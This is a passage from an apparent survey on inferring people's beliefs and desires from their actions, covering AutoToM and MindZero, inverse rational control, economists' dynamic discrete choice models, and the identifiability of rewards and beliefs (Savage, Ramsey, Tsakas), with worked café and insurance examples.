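H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, |M| is the number of mental states in the model, and α is the penalty for each one. In one story, a barista, Noor, fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Noor then makes a cappuccino with the milk in the jug. From the last event alone, AutoToM gives a 50% chance that she thinks it is oat milk. When it includes the earlier events, the chance rises to 90%. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so including them is worthwhile if the total penalty for the extra mental states is less than 0.37.

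This rule favours confident answers, which aren't always accurate. Suppose Café A really is open only one morning in five. A model that leaves out beliefs would treat Maya as if she knew this, and would infer from her visit a 90% probability that A is worth 4 to her. AutoToM might stop there, although allowing for the possibility that she was mistaken would lower the probability to 63%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise that a mental state is relevant.

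They tested it with GPT-4o on five sets of questions about stories and household scenes. The last column gives the best score on each set among three models that reason at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

| Benchmark | AutoToM | GPT-4o alone | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 88.3% | 77.0% | 89.4% |
| BigToM | 86.9% | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 83.0% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
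| MuMA-ToM | 81.4% | 63.6% | 82.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 72.5% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 82.4% | 63.4% | 74.2% |

AutoToM scored higher than GPT-4o on every benchmark and had the highest average. But on all but MMToM-QA, at least one reasoning model did as well or better. The descriptions in MMToM-QA are unusually long, so tracking each event and belief separately helps more there.

Zhang and colleagues also gave AutoToM written descriptions of the animations from Baker's experiments. Its correlations with human judgements were 0.93 for goals in the mazes, 0.88 for desires in the food-truck scenes and 0.73 for beliefs. The correlations for desires and beliefs are close to those of the models that Baker and colleagues built specifically for the task. The reasoning model o3-mini had a slightly higher correlation for the mazes, at 0.97, but only 0.52 for desires and 0.03 for beliefs.

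### Training a model to infer in one step

AutoToM has to consult a language model many times for each question, which is a problem for a robot that must keep up with someone laying a table. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to propose explanations and their probabilities in one go. The training doesn't require anyone to label what people believed or wanted. The model sees a series of actions, lists several explanations mᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, and receives a reward:

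reward = Σ qᵢ · log[P(actions | mᵢ) · P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

The first part of the reward is higher when the explanations are plausible in advance and make the actions probable, and the second is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly across them. For a fixed list of explanations, the reward is highest when the probabilities match the posterior from Bayes' rule.

In the café example, a model that listed the four combinations of belief and desire with their correct posteriors after Maya's visit would earn a reward of −0.68. Splitting the probability evenly would earn −1.29, and putting it all on the most probable combination would earn −1.39. Training therefore pushes the model towards the answer that the full algorithm would compute, without running the algorithm each time.

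The prior discourages the model from proposing goals so broad that almost any action would seem to serve them. In household tasks, for example, the model could propose that the person wants to put every object in the kitchen on the table. A larger language model therefore assesses whether each proposed goal is reasonable. The same larger model also estimates how probable the actions are, so MindZero can learn its mistakes about how people behave.

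MindZero's best score on MMToM-QA was 77.8%, using a version of Llama with only 3 billion parameters. Without MindZero's training, this model scored 34.8%, which is worse than guessing, since each question has two possible answers. AutoToM scored 51.0% with the same model, using about five times as much computing, and 80.2% with the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 scored 73.5% on its own when it could reason first, so newer language models have closed much of the gap. PIP-ToM scored 95%, well above all of these.

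Explicit inverse planning doesn't always help a strong language model. In a second test, models had to infer which of several coloured blocks a figure meant to move. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.0% alone and 47.0% with AutoToM, although AutoToM worked from a written description instead of a picture. MindZero scored 95.0%, but the figure was simulated and mostly took the shortest route, and the planner that scored MindZero's explanations in training used similar knowledge. The result shows that a small model can learn to infer goals from actions when the planner is known, which is easier than inferring the goals of a person whose way of planning is unknown.

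MindZero also helped real people with simulated housework. Twelve students did four tasks on a computer, with an assistant that inferred what they were trying to do and fetched things for them. With MindZero, they worked 19.7% faster than they did alone, compared with 2.6% for the same small model without the training. Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference from MindZero was not statistically significant. In earlier tests with simulated people, a version of MindZero that proposed only one explanation at a time gave a 10.3% speed-up, compared with 19.1% for the full version. An assistant that considers several possible goals can start by fetching something they all require, such as a plate, whereas it might fetch the wrong things if it settled on one goal too early.

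## Recover a mistaken model of how the world works

Most of the methods so far allow a person to be wrong about the current state of the world but not about how it changes. A player searching for a key may open the wrong box, but she always knows what opening a box does. Real people can also be wrong about what will happen next, for example about how long a car takes to stop on ice or whether a café ever closes early.

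If Maya thinks Café A is open when it is closed, one look at the door will correct her. But if she wrongly thinks cafés never close early, she can see at three o'clock that A is open and still plan her afternoon badly. In POMDP terms, her belief about the present state is correct but her transition rule is wrong. Seeing the café more clearly wouldn't fix that rule, and she may make the same mistake next week.

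### Sensible plans that look foolish

Suppose Maya has seen that A is open and B is shut for repairs. She also has a parcel to post. Coffee at A is worth 2 to her, and posting the parcel first adds 0.2 because the queue is short now. She thinks there is a 95% chance that A will still be open afterwards, so she values posting first at 0.95 × 2 + 0.2 = 2.1, slightly more than having coffee first. But A often closes early on quiet afternoons, and the real chance is 30%.

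An observer who assumes that Maya knows the real chance will calculate that posting first was worth only 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 = 0.8. If he already knows how much she values the coffee, her choice looks like a mistake that softmax choice with β = 3 would produce less than 3% of the time. If he doesn't know, and assumes she maximises utility, he will infer that the coffee's value u satisfies 0.3u + 0.2 ≥ u. That puts u below 0.29, so he concludes that she hardly cares about the coffee. He would also expect a sign with A's real closing times to make no difference to her, when in fact she would go straight in if she saw it.

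An observer who knew the coffee was worth 2 could instead learn about her model of the world. She must have thought A had at least a 90% chance of staying open, because otherwise posting first would have been the worse plan.

### A player who misunderstands the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used known goals in this way in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to help people who struggle with a control interface because they misunderstand what the controls do. Their algorithm uses a person's attempts at tasks with known goals to find rules of motion under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. When the person presses a button, the algorithm uses those rules to infer what they expect to happen, then takes the real action that comes closest to producing it.

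Twelve people tried this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down gently. The rules that best explained their play had the game running more slowly than it really did. With the translation, the players landed more often and crashed less. The inferred rules were therefore useful, but the players may not have believed them. Someone with slow reactions might play as if the game were slower while knowing its true speed.

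### Inverse rational control

Lunar Lander players can see the whole state of the game. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) took on the harder case of a subject that sees only part of the world. They jointly infer the subject's rewards, its model of how the world changes and its beliefs at each moment. They are interested in neuroscience, where researchers need to know what a subject's beliefs are before they can find out how its brain represents them.

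The method depends on a distinction between optimal and rational behaviour. An optimal subject does what is best given how the task works, while a rational one does what is best given how it thinks the task works. Each subject therefore acts optimally in a POMDP of its own. This has the same structure as the real task, but it may have different numbers in it. Wu and colleagues write φ for the numbers that govern the real task and θ for the subject's version of them, together with its rewards and costs. The experimenter knows φ, having built the task, and searches for θ:

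1. Define a family of POMDPs that covers the plausible values of θ.
2. For each θ under consideration, compute the policy that would be best if θ were true.
3. Work out what a subject with that θ would have believed at each moment, given what it had perceived and done.
4. Use the policy to find the probability of each recorded action, and add up the logarithms.
5. Adjust θ to raise the total, and repeat until it stops rising.

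When the experimenter can see everything the subject perceived, the total is:

score(θ) = Σ log P(aₜ | bₜ, θ), where bₜ = update(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

θ appears in both halves because it determines what the subject concludes from each perception as well as what it does about it. φ doesn't appear, because the real task has already had its effect on the perceptions in the record. The search returns the single θ with the highest score, unlike the algorithms that give a probability to every candidate.

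### Food in two boxes

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random, and the box's colour gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal can wait, walk or press a button to open a box. Food is worth 1, pressing the button costs 0.3, and walking from one box to the other costs 0.4. Resting halfway between them earns 0.2. The animal follows softmax choice with β = 5, and it has the wrong numbers for the task:

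| | Real value | Animal's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears, box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Two settings for the colours (further apart means a clearer hint) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.66 |

Suppose the animal has just emptied box 1, and ignore the colours. The real chance that food has returned is 15% after one step, 27% after two and 37% after three. Because of its errors, the animal thinks the chances are 20%, 34% and 44%. If only the next press mattered, pressing would be worthwhile once the chance passed 30%, so the animal presses after two steps when it should wait for three. An experimenter who assumed it knew the real rates would see it press at a 27% chance of food, and would infer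 that the effort of pressing matters to it less than 0.27 times as much as the food. That estimate would be too low because the experimenter missed the animal's mistaken belief about how fast food returns.

From 5,000 time steps of perceptions and actions, the algorithm recovered values of θ close to the animal's. The beliefs it inferred for each moment correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs. Wu and colleagues then built a second simulated animal from the inferred values, and it pressed, walked and rested about as often as the first.

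The estimates weren't exact, which Wu and colleagues attribute to limited data. They also report that a higher estimated penalty for pressing made up for a mismatch in the rates. This is expected, since an animal that rarely presses may be pessimistic about food or may dislike pressing. The published results come from one simulated animal and a "typical" set of data, so they don't show how often the method fails. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) added simulated brain activity to the foraging task and again recovered the model and the rewards.

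### Catching fireflies

The foraging task is small enough that a computer can solve it again for every θ it tries. Wu and colleagues kept it small partly by sorting the animal's confidence into a limited number of levels, reasoning that an animal probably can't tell 70% confidence from 80%. With continuous movement, solving the task again for every θ would take far too long.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, do the planning in advance. They train neural networks on many simulated versions of a task, each with a different θ. The networks take θ and the subject's current belief as inputs and learn to choose the best action for any θ in the training range. The researchers can then search for the subject's own θ without planning again for each value they try.

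Their test was a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. A target, the "firefly", flashes briefly on an empty plain, and the subject earns a reward by steering to where it was and stopping there. The plain has no landmarks, and the subject can judge its speed only from how the ground's texture flows past. The subject therefore has to keep track of its own position, and grows less certain of it while moving.

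One of the numbers in θ is the control gain, which is how far the subject expects to move for a given push on the controls. Suppose a player thinks a full push moves her at 1 metre per second, but the real speed is 1.25. With no feedback, she would push for four seconds to reach a firefly four metres away and stop a metre past it. An observer who assumed she knew the real speed might conclude that she liked to stop beyond the target.

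Daptardar and colleagues first simulated subjects that moved along a line without feedback, and recovered the gain and noise these subjects assumed in their own movement. They then recovered separate gains for moving forward and turning, along with the noise, in the full task. The true value almost always lay within the 95% error bars. These tests covered the subjects' beliefs about the controls, not their desires.

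In a later paper with the same title, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) dealt more fully with the fact that an experimenter can't see what reaches the subject's brain. Their algorithm draws 50 possible histories of perceptions that fit the record and averages over them. With data from 500 fireflies, each with about 5 to 15 recorded steps, the estimates closely matched the simulated subjects' real values. The error roughly halved each time the number of fireflies quadrupled. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, complained that it described the simulated subjects in too little detail for anyone to repeat the experiment from the text alone, though the researchers had supplied their code.

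All these simulated subjects were rational under some θ that the algorithm could find. Recovering that θ is good evidence that the search works, but it can't show that animals or people behave this way. Daptardar and colleagues make the same point about real data, noting that a best-fitting θ always exists, whether or not the subject belongs to the family of models.

The method also assumes that θ stays fixed. Maya would presumably change her mind about cafés after finding a few doors locked, and a single θ fitted to the whole period would describe her badly before and after she did. Daptardar and colleagues suggest treating the numbers in the task as hidden facts that change slowly and that the subject also tries to track. The experimenter would then infer how the subject expects those numbers to change. This seems to me to describe learning correctly, but it makes the planning problem larger.

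### Monkeys and people

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) later applied inverse rational control to real monkeys, which performed the firefly task by steering with a joystick. The fitted model suggested that the monkeys valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, and that they changed how much they relied on what they saw when the controls behaved unexpectedly.

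*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues) compared 14 autistic people with 25 neurotypical people. The researchers inferred about ten numbers for each person, including control gains, several kinds of noise and the effort of moving the joystick. For any single number, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty. The groups separated better on all the numbers together, and the gain each person assumed for turning contributed most.

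The fitted models suggest that the autistic participants underestimated how fast they were turning and found moving the joystick less costly. Someone who underestimates their turning will keep turning for too long, which fits these participants' more sharply curved paths. A lower cost of movement fits their faster acceleration at the start of each trial. This difference in cost is a difference in desires, in the broad sense used here, and a method that assigned everyone the same costs would have had to attribute the faster acceleration to a difference in perception or skill.

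The comparison includes only 39 people, with ten numbers for each. In a sample this small, a computer can often find some combination of the numbers that separates two groups by chance, so the separation needs testing on new participants. In a fuller account, *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder* (2026), Chen and colleagues report that the detailed paths could distinguish the groups but overall success at the task could not. They again find a lower cost of action in the autistic group, and differences in how much weight people give to what they see.

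### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists study the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Their models describe someone who repeatedly picks from a short list of options, such as keeping a car or replacing it, while thinking about the consequences.

Rawat and Rust describe how these models divide the situation into a part the researcher records, s, and a part only the person knows. Maya may go to A on one Tuesday and B on the next because she has arranged to meet a friend at B. Both choices are the best ones for her, but they look random to anyone who doesn't know about the friend.

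The private part adds a random amount to the value of each action. If these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, and are independent of one another and over time, the person's choices follow the softmax formula:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here r is the immediate reward and p is the person's belief about which situation s′ will come next. The discount factor δ reduces the value of later rewards. V is the value the person expects from a situation before learning the private reasons that will apply on the day. If she can choose between two cafés tomorrow, each worth 1, and β = 1, then V is 1.69, which is more than 1 because she will be able to choose whichever café suits her better. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement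 learning leaves this bonus out because it treats the randomness in her choices as error, from which she would expect no benefit.

p is hard to infer from choices alone. With ten situations and two actions, a complete policy contains only ten independent numbers, while p consists of 200 probabilities. Most models therefore assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. The researcher can then estimate p by counting how often each action in each situation led to each next situation, and use the choices to estimate the rewards.

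This assumption is reasonable for a commuter who has taken the same train for ten years, but much less so for someone buying a first house. It is also easy to make without noticing. Some newer methods, called model-free because they never estimate p, put the recorded sequences of events straight into the calculation. Those sequences contain what actually happened next, but the formula requires what the person expected. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods therefore assume rational expectations too. In the example of Maya and her parcel, such a method would use all the afternoons when A closed early instead of her confidence that it wouldn't, and would again infer that she doesn't much like the coffee.

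### Estimating beliefs without rational expectations

If researchers drop the assumption, they need to replace it, most simply with a reward they already know. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Rust and three colleagues. A server chooses where to aim, and it is fair to assume that winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can use the choice of direction to infer how the server thinks each kind of serve affects the chance of winning. Rust and his colleagues found that servers played suboptimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs.

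Few decisions have such a clear reward, but choices made at different times can also help reveal beliefs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a result by An, Hu and Xiao for decisions with a known end date. If people's rewards and their beliefs about how the situation changes stay the same throughout, researchers can recover those beliefs. Suppose Maya has a loyalty card that expires on Friday. Her choice on Friday depends only on what she enjoys that day, while her choice on Thursday also depends on what she expects A to offer on Friday. Comparing the two gives information about her expectations. For decisions without an end date, An, Hu and Xiao need the stronger assumption that people have correct beliefs about at least one part of the situation.

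When firms compete, each firm's decisions also depend on its beliefs about what its rivals will do. One way to estimate these beliefs requires a variable that changes a rival's behaviour without directly affecting the firm's own profits, along with reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a study that found significant evidence of biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming that the company's beliefs were unbiased made the estimated effect of competition substantially too small.

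Another approach, rational inattention, assumes that people start with a prior belief and decide how much effort to put into gathering information before choosing. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that a researcher can in principle infer this prior from people's choices, even if it is mistaken, after working out the rewards and the effort that information takes. But if the prior is unknown, choices determine only some features of one part of the rewards, so a complete answer requires outside information.

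Researchers can also ask people what they expect, as Manski recommended. They would learn more by asking Maya once when she thinks A closes than by watching her post parcels for months. Laboratory experiments provide another check, because the experimenter sets the payments and knows what a person following Bayes' rule would believe. Rawat and Rust cite one in which subjects chose poorly because their beliefs departed from that rule.

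They add that economists and computer scientists have done relatively little to determine whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best option. The two problems call for different help. If Maya doesn't know that A closes early, a sign on the door will fix the problem. If she knows but doesn't work out what that means for her plans, she could still arrive too late despite the sign.

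## Find out which other beliefs and desires fit equally well

Suppose an observer has found a belief and a utility function that reproduce everything Maya does. Other pairs may reproduce her behaviour just as well but describe her very differently. To see how many there are, assume that Maya is a perfect maximiser and that the observer knows her whole policy, so that any remaining ambiguity can't come from noise or missing data.

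### Differences in units

As in the umbrella example, the zero point and unit of Maya's utilities are arbitrary, and this is also true when rewards add up over time. If Maya received an extra reward of c at every step of her life, and her discount factor were δ, every policy would gain the same total, c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ), so the best policy would still be the best.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability. They regard it as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents, and remove it by giving the lowest reward a value of 0 and the highest a value of 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. (Freeman's bounded whole numbers limit the same freedom without removing it.)

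It is also possible that Maya doesn't care about anything. Every policy, including hers, is optimal for someone who is indifferent to everything, so no observation can rule this out. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right rewards only for people who have some preference. Hardly anyone has none, so this exception rarely matters.

### Different rewards, same route

Amin and Singh use the term experimental unidentifiability for a more serious problem, in which really different desires lead to the same behaviour in one environment. In their example, a figure in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square, x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. In the original maze, both explanations predict the same route from every starting point. Moving the walls can distinguish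 the two explanations. If the figure goes to y when x is 11 steps away and y is 4, it must value y.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions share the same optimal policies in a given environment. A new reward function R′ has the same optimal actions as the old one if there is some set of numbers Ψ, one for each situation s, such that for every action a:

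E[R′(s, a, s′) + δ · Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality if a was optimal in s and strict inequality if it wasn't

Here s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and Ψ(s) is the value of being in s under the new rewards. An observer can choose any Ψ, then give each optimal action the reward that makes the two sides equal and every other action any reward too low to make them equal. So if Maya always crosses the river by the bridge, the ferry may be slightly worse for her or far worse.

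Potential shaping is a family of changes to the reward that don't alter the best policy in any environment. It adds δ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation. Suppose Φ is 3 for the town square and 0 everywhere else, and δ is 0.9. Maya then gets an extra 2.7 for entering the square and loses 3 when she leaves. If she leaves one step later, that loss is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 at the time she enters, so the two cancel. We can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys arriving in the square and hates leaving it, or feels nothing either way.

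This is harmless as long as the observer attaches the extra reward to arriving in the square. Rawat and Rust warn against attaching it to the action instead. Suppose the observer records that Maya gets 2.7 for walking down Mill Street, which leads to the square, and roadworks then divert the street to the bus station. He still credits her with 2.7 for taking it, although she no longer loses the 3 for leaving the square. He may then wrongly predict that she will go out of her way to walk down Mill Street.

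Chance creates further ambiguity, because a maximiser's choice depends only on the average reward. Suppose Maya chooses to play a coin-toss game over something worth 4.5 to her. Winning may be worth 10 to her and losing 0. Or winning may be worth 4 and losing 6, because winners have to go up on stage. Both versions average 5 with a fair coin. If the game switches to a coin that wins nine times in ten, the first version averages 9, so she would keep playing, but the second averages 4.2, so she would stop. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action's consequences change in this way, the old data may put no limit on its average reward. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome as well as the action, as they do in this game.

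Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. An assistant that only has to choose well in Maya's present surroundings can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as hers. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the data can still determine a quantity that depends on the rewards if every reward function that fits the data gives that quantity the same value.

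### Trading belief against desire

In these examples, the observer knows what Maya believes. If he doesn't, the ambiguity is much worse. In the café example, going to Café A is worth p · u and going to Café B is worth 1. A is worth 1.2 if p is 0.8 and u is 1.5, but also if p is 0.3 and u is 4. Maya goes to A in both cases, and even if she chose by softmax, she would go to A with the same probability in both.

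A bet might tell them apart. Suppose Maya can stay at home and receive a prize worth 2 to her if A turns out to be open. If p is 0.8, the bet is worth 1.6 and she prefers it to either café. If p is 0.3, it is worth only 0.6 and she turns it down.

But the test assumes that the prize is worth 2 whenever she wins it. With state-dependent utility, the same prize can be worth different amounts in different states of the world. Write U(a, s) for the utility of action a when the state is s, and P(s) for the person's belief. Now take any other belief Q that gives every state a positive probability, and rescale the utilities state by state:

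U′(a, s) = [P(s) / Q(s)] · U(a, s)

The expected utility of every action is then the same as before, because Q(s) cancels:

Σ Q(s) · U′(a, s) = Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

No choice between actions can therefore distinguish the new pair from the old one. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives this derivation as the standard statement of the problem. For Maya, changing the belief from 0.8 to 0.3 means multiplying every utility by 0.8/0.3 when A is open and by 0.2/0.7 when it is closed:

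| | Original: A open | Original: A closed | Rescaled: A open | Rescaled: A closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Go to A | 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Go to B | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
| Take the bet | 2 | 0 | 5.33 | 0 |

In both versions, A is worth 1.2, B is worth 1 and the bet is worth 1.6. The rescaled version could hold if, for example, A opens only in good weather and Maya enjoys everything more when the sun is out.

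Watching her learn doesn't distinguish the two versions either. Suppose she sees someone with a fresh cup of coffee from A, which is 16 times as probable if A is open as if it is closed. Her belief that A is open rises to 0.985 in the original version and 0.873 in the rescaled one. A, B and the bet are now worth 1.48, 1 and 1.97 in the original, and 3.49, 2.36 and 4.65 in the rescaled one. Each rescaled value is 2.36 times the original, so she makes the same choices in both.

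Behaviour also can't show how much she likes a state for its own sake. If sunshine adds 50 to her utility wherever she has breakfast, it doesn't affect which café she picks. An observer can predict her choice without knowing how much she likes sunshine, but would need to know it to decide whether to move her to a sunnier town.

### Savage's assumption

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, that person can be described as maximising expected utility with a single probability for each event. The probabilities are unique only because Savage selects the description in which a prize is worth the same in every state, so the theorem doesn't show that choices alone reveal beliefs. His selection rules out the rescaled version of Maya, for whom B is worth 2.67 on some mornings and 0.29 on others.

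Tsakas points out that people often confuse this assumption with a weaker one, that a person ranks prizes in the same order in every state. An observer can test the weaker assumption, for example by checking whether Maya always prefers a coffee to nothing, and both versions of her pass that test. But the observer can't tell from any of her choices between bets whether a coffee is worth the same to her in both states.

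The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage, who replied that it was serious but that he would live with it until something better came along.

Tsakas adapts the example from their letters. A man has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition that has left him paralysed, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. Insurance that costs $10,000 pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and his wife is indifferent between buying it and not. Buying it loses her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he doesn't. If r is her probability that he recovers, and a dollar is worth g times as much to her if he does, her indifference means that:

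r · g · 10,000 = (1 − r) · 90,000

An observer who follows Savage sets g to 1 and concludes that she is 90% sure her husband will recover. But she loves him, and money would be worth far more to her if they could enjoy it together. If g is 81, the same indifference means she gives him only a 10% chance of recovery.

Every version predicts the same decisions about insurance, so some theorists have replied that the choice of g is just a convention. But people also want to know beliefs for other reasons. Tsakas mentions predicting whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), he adds the case of an investor who asks an expert about future house prices. The investor wants to use the expert's belief in her own decision, and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

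### Ramsey's coin

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure beliefs and desires in *Truth and Probability* (1931). His method starts with an ethically neutral proposition, which *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* defines as one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the person. "This coin will land heads" is a plausible example.

Suppose Maya prefers tea to water. She is offered "tea if heads, water if tails" or "water if heads, tea if tails", and doesn't mind which she gets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, this indifference is how Ramsey defines a probability of one half. If h is her probability of heads, then:

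h · U(tea) + (1 − h) · U(water) = h · U(water) + (1 − h) · U(tea)

Since the two drinks have different utilities, h must be 1/2.

The observer can now use the coin to measure how much Maya values different outcomes. Let the best outcome be worth 1 and the worst 0. Anything Maya considers as good as tossing the coin between them is worth 1/2, and anything as good as a toss between that and the best outcome is worth 3/4. Repeating this gives a scale as fine as the observer likes. The observer can then use this scale to find her other probabilities. If she is indifferent between getting something worth 3/4 for certain and a bet that gives her the best outcome if A is open and the worst if it isn't, she thinks A is open with probability 3/4.

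To avoid Savage's problem, the observer has to include in the outcomes everything the person cares about, such as whether A is open. In the insurance example, the observer might offer the wife two imaginary gambles. In both, her husband recovers if the coin lands heads and stays paralysed if it lands tails. The first pays her $1,000 only on heads, and the second pays her $81,000 only on tails. If she is indifferent between them, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he stays paralysed. Her decision about the insurance then implies a belief of 10%.

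A coin can't decide whether her husband recovers, so she has to say what she would choose in a situation that can't happen, and her answer may be unreliable. The method also needs a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to her. A coin toss would be a bad choice if she had bet on it, and the observer needs to know something about her desires to rule this out. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new theorem that avoids the need for such a proposition.

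### Tsakas's proxy

Tsakas's method uses bets that someone could actually offer. Suppose the husband enters a trial of a promising drug, and his wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is that he got it if he stays paralysed.

The observer can check her answers by offering her bets. Suppose a bet on the drug counts only if he recovers. He is then well whether she wins or loses, so it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her when he is well.

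Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. With r as her overall probability that he recovers during the trial, her answers have to agree with the known 50%:

0.8 · r + 0.4 · (1 − r) = 0.5

So r is 0.25, and her beliefs must be:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If he had the placebo, his probability of recovering is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. The placebo does nothing, so she also believed he had a 10% chance before anyone mentioned a trial.

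Tsakas calls the drug a proxy, and it must meet four conditions. First, once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he had. She would care if the drug had nasty side effects. Second, some result, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. Third, she must accept the announced 50%. Finally, she must think that the drug affects recovery. If she gave the same answer to both questions, any value of r would fit.

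These assumptions are easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not her husband recovers. The observer is also free to look for another proxy if one of them fails. For example, the wife might hear that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. Or she might learn that half of all men carry a gene linked to recovery. Tsakas compares this freedom to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption about one variable with a more believable one about another.

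The method needs precise answers. If the wife answered 45% instead of 40% to the second question, the inferred belief would fall from 10% to about 6%. She must also reason consistently about conditional probabilities, which many people find hard.

Once the observer knows her belief, they can work out from the insurance that g is 81. This shows how much more she values a dollar if her husband recovers. It doesn't show how much she wants him to recover, because adding any fixed amount to her utility in that state would leave all her bets unchanged.

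Her efforts to help him recover could show more. Tsakas traces this idea to the economist Jacques Drèze, who studied people whose own actions affect which state occurs. This approach works only while the outcome is undecided. Edi Karni, another economist, proposed offering increasingly large payments until they outweigh the differences between states, which would be ruinously expensive with real money. Jay Lu's more recent method gives the person different information and records how often they make each choice, which may take a lot of data.

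### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh, who take the agent's beliefs as correct, asked how much an experimenter could learn about its rewards by building any environment she liked. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Pair up the possible states and let the agent either stay in its own state or move to its partner's. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
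2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds by repeated halving until the agent is almost indifferent.

One environment can test many states at once. With 1,024 states, the two tournaments take 10 environments each, and locating every reward to within 1% of the range takes seven more, for a total of 27. The second stage measures desires much as Ramsey did, except that the experimenter sets the odds and assumes that the agent knows them. If Maya is told the odds are 50% but thinks the game is rigged, the algorithm's estimate of what she wants will be wrong.

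Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many estimates they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square. They proposed choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Later work on choosing environments for transfer takes the same approach.

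Softmax choice makes the task easier because its randomness reveals how strong a preference is. If someone goes to A 73% of the time and to B otherwise, we can work out how much they prefer A relative to the noise. A perfect maximiser would go to A every time, however slight the preference. But behaviour in one environment still isn't enough to determine the rewards, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain by counting in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With 10 situations and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 20 independent numbers, since the three probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of being in each situation, because choices depend on both the reward for an action and the value of what it leads to.

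Cao and colleagues proved that observing a person in a second environment normally determines their rewards up to an added constant, if the two environments differ enough. Observing people with the same desires but different discount factors can also be enough. Suppose a student walks to the library every day, perhaps for the books or perhaps for the walk. If a less patient student who wants the same things stays at home, the first student probably goes for the books.

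These results all assume that the person understands each new environment. If Maya doesn't know that a wall has moved, she will plan her route for the old maze. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies ambiguity in both an agent's model of the world and its rewards, and derives guarantees about the agent's behaviour in some new situations.

### Asking what information a person wants

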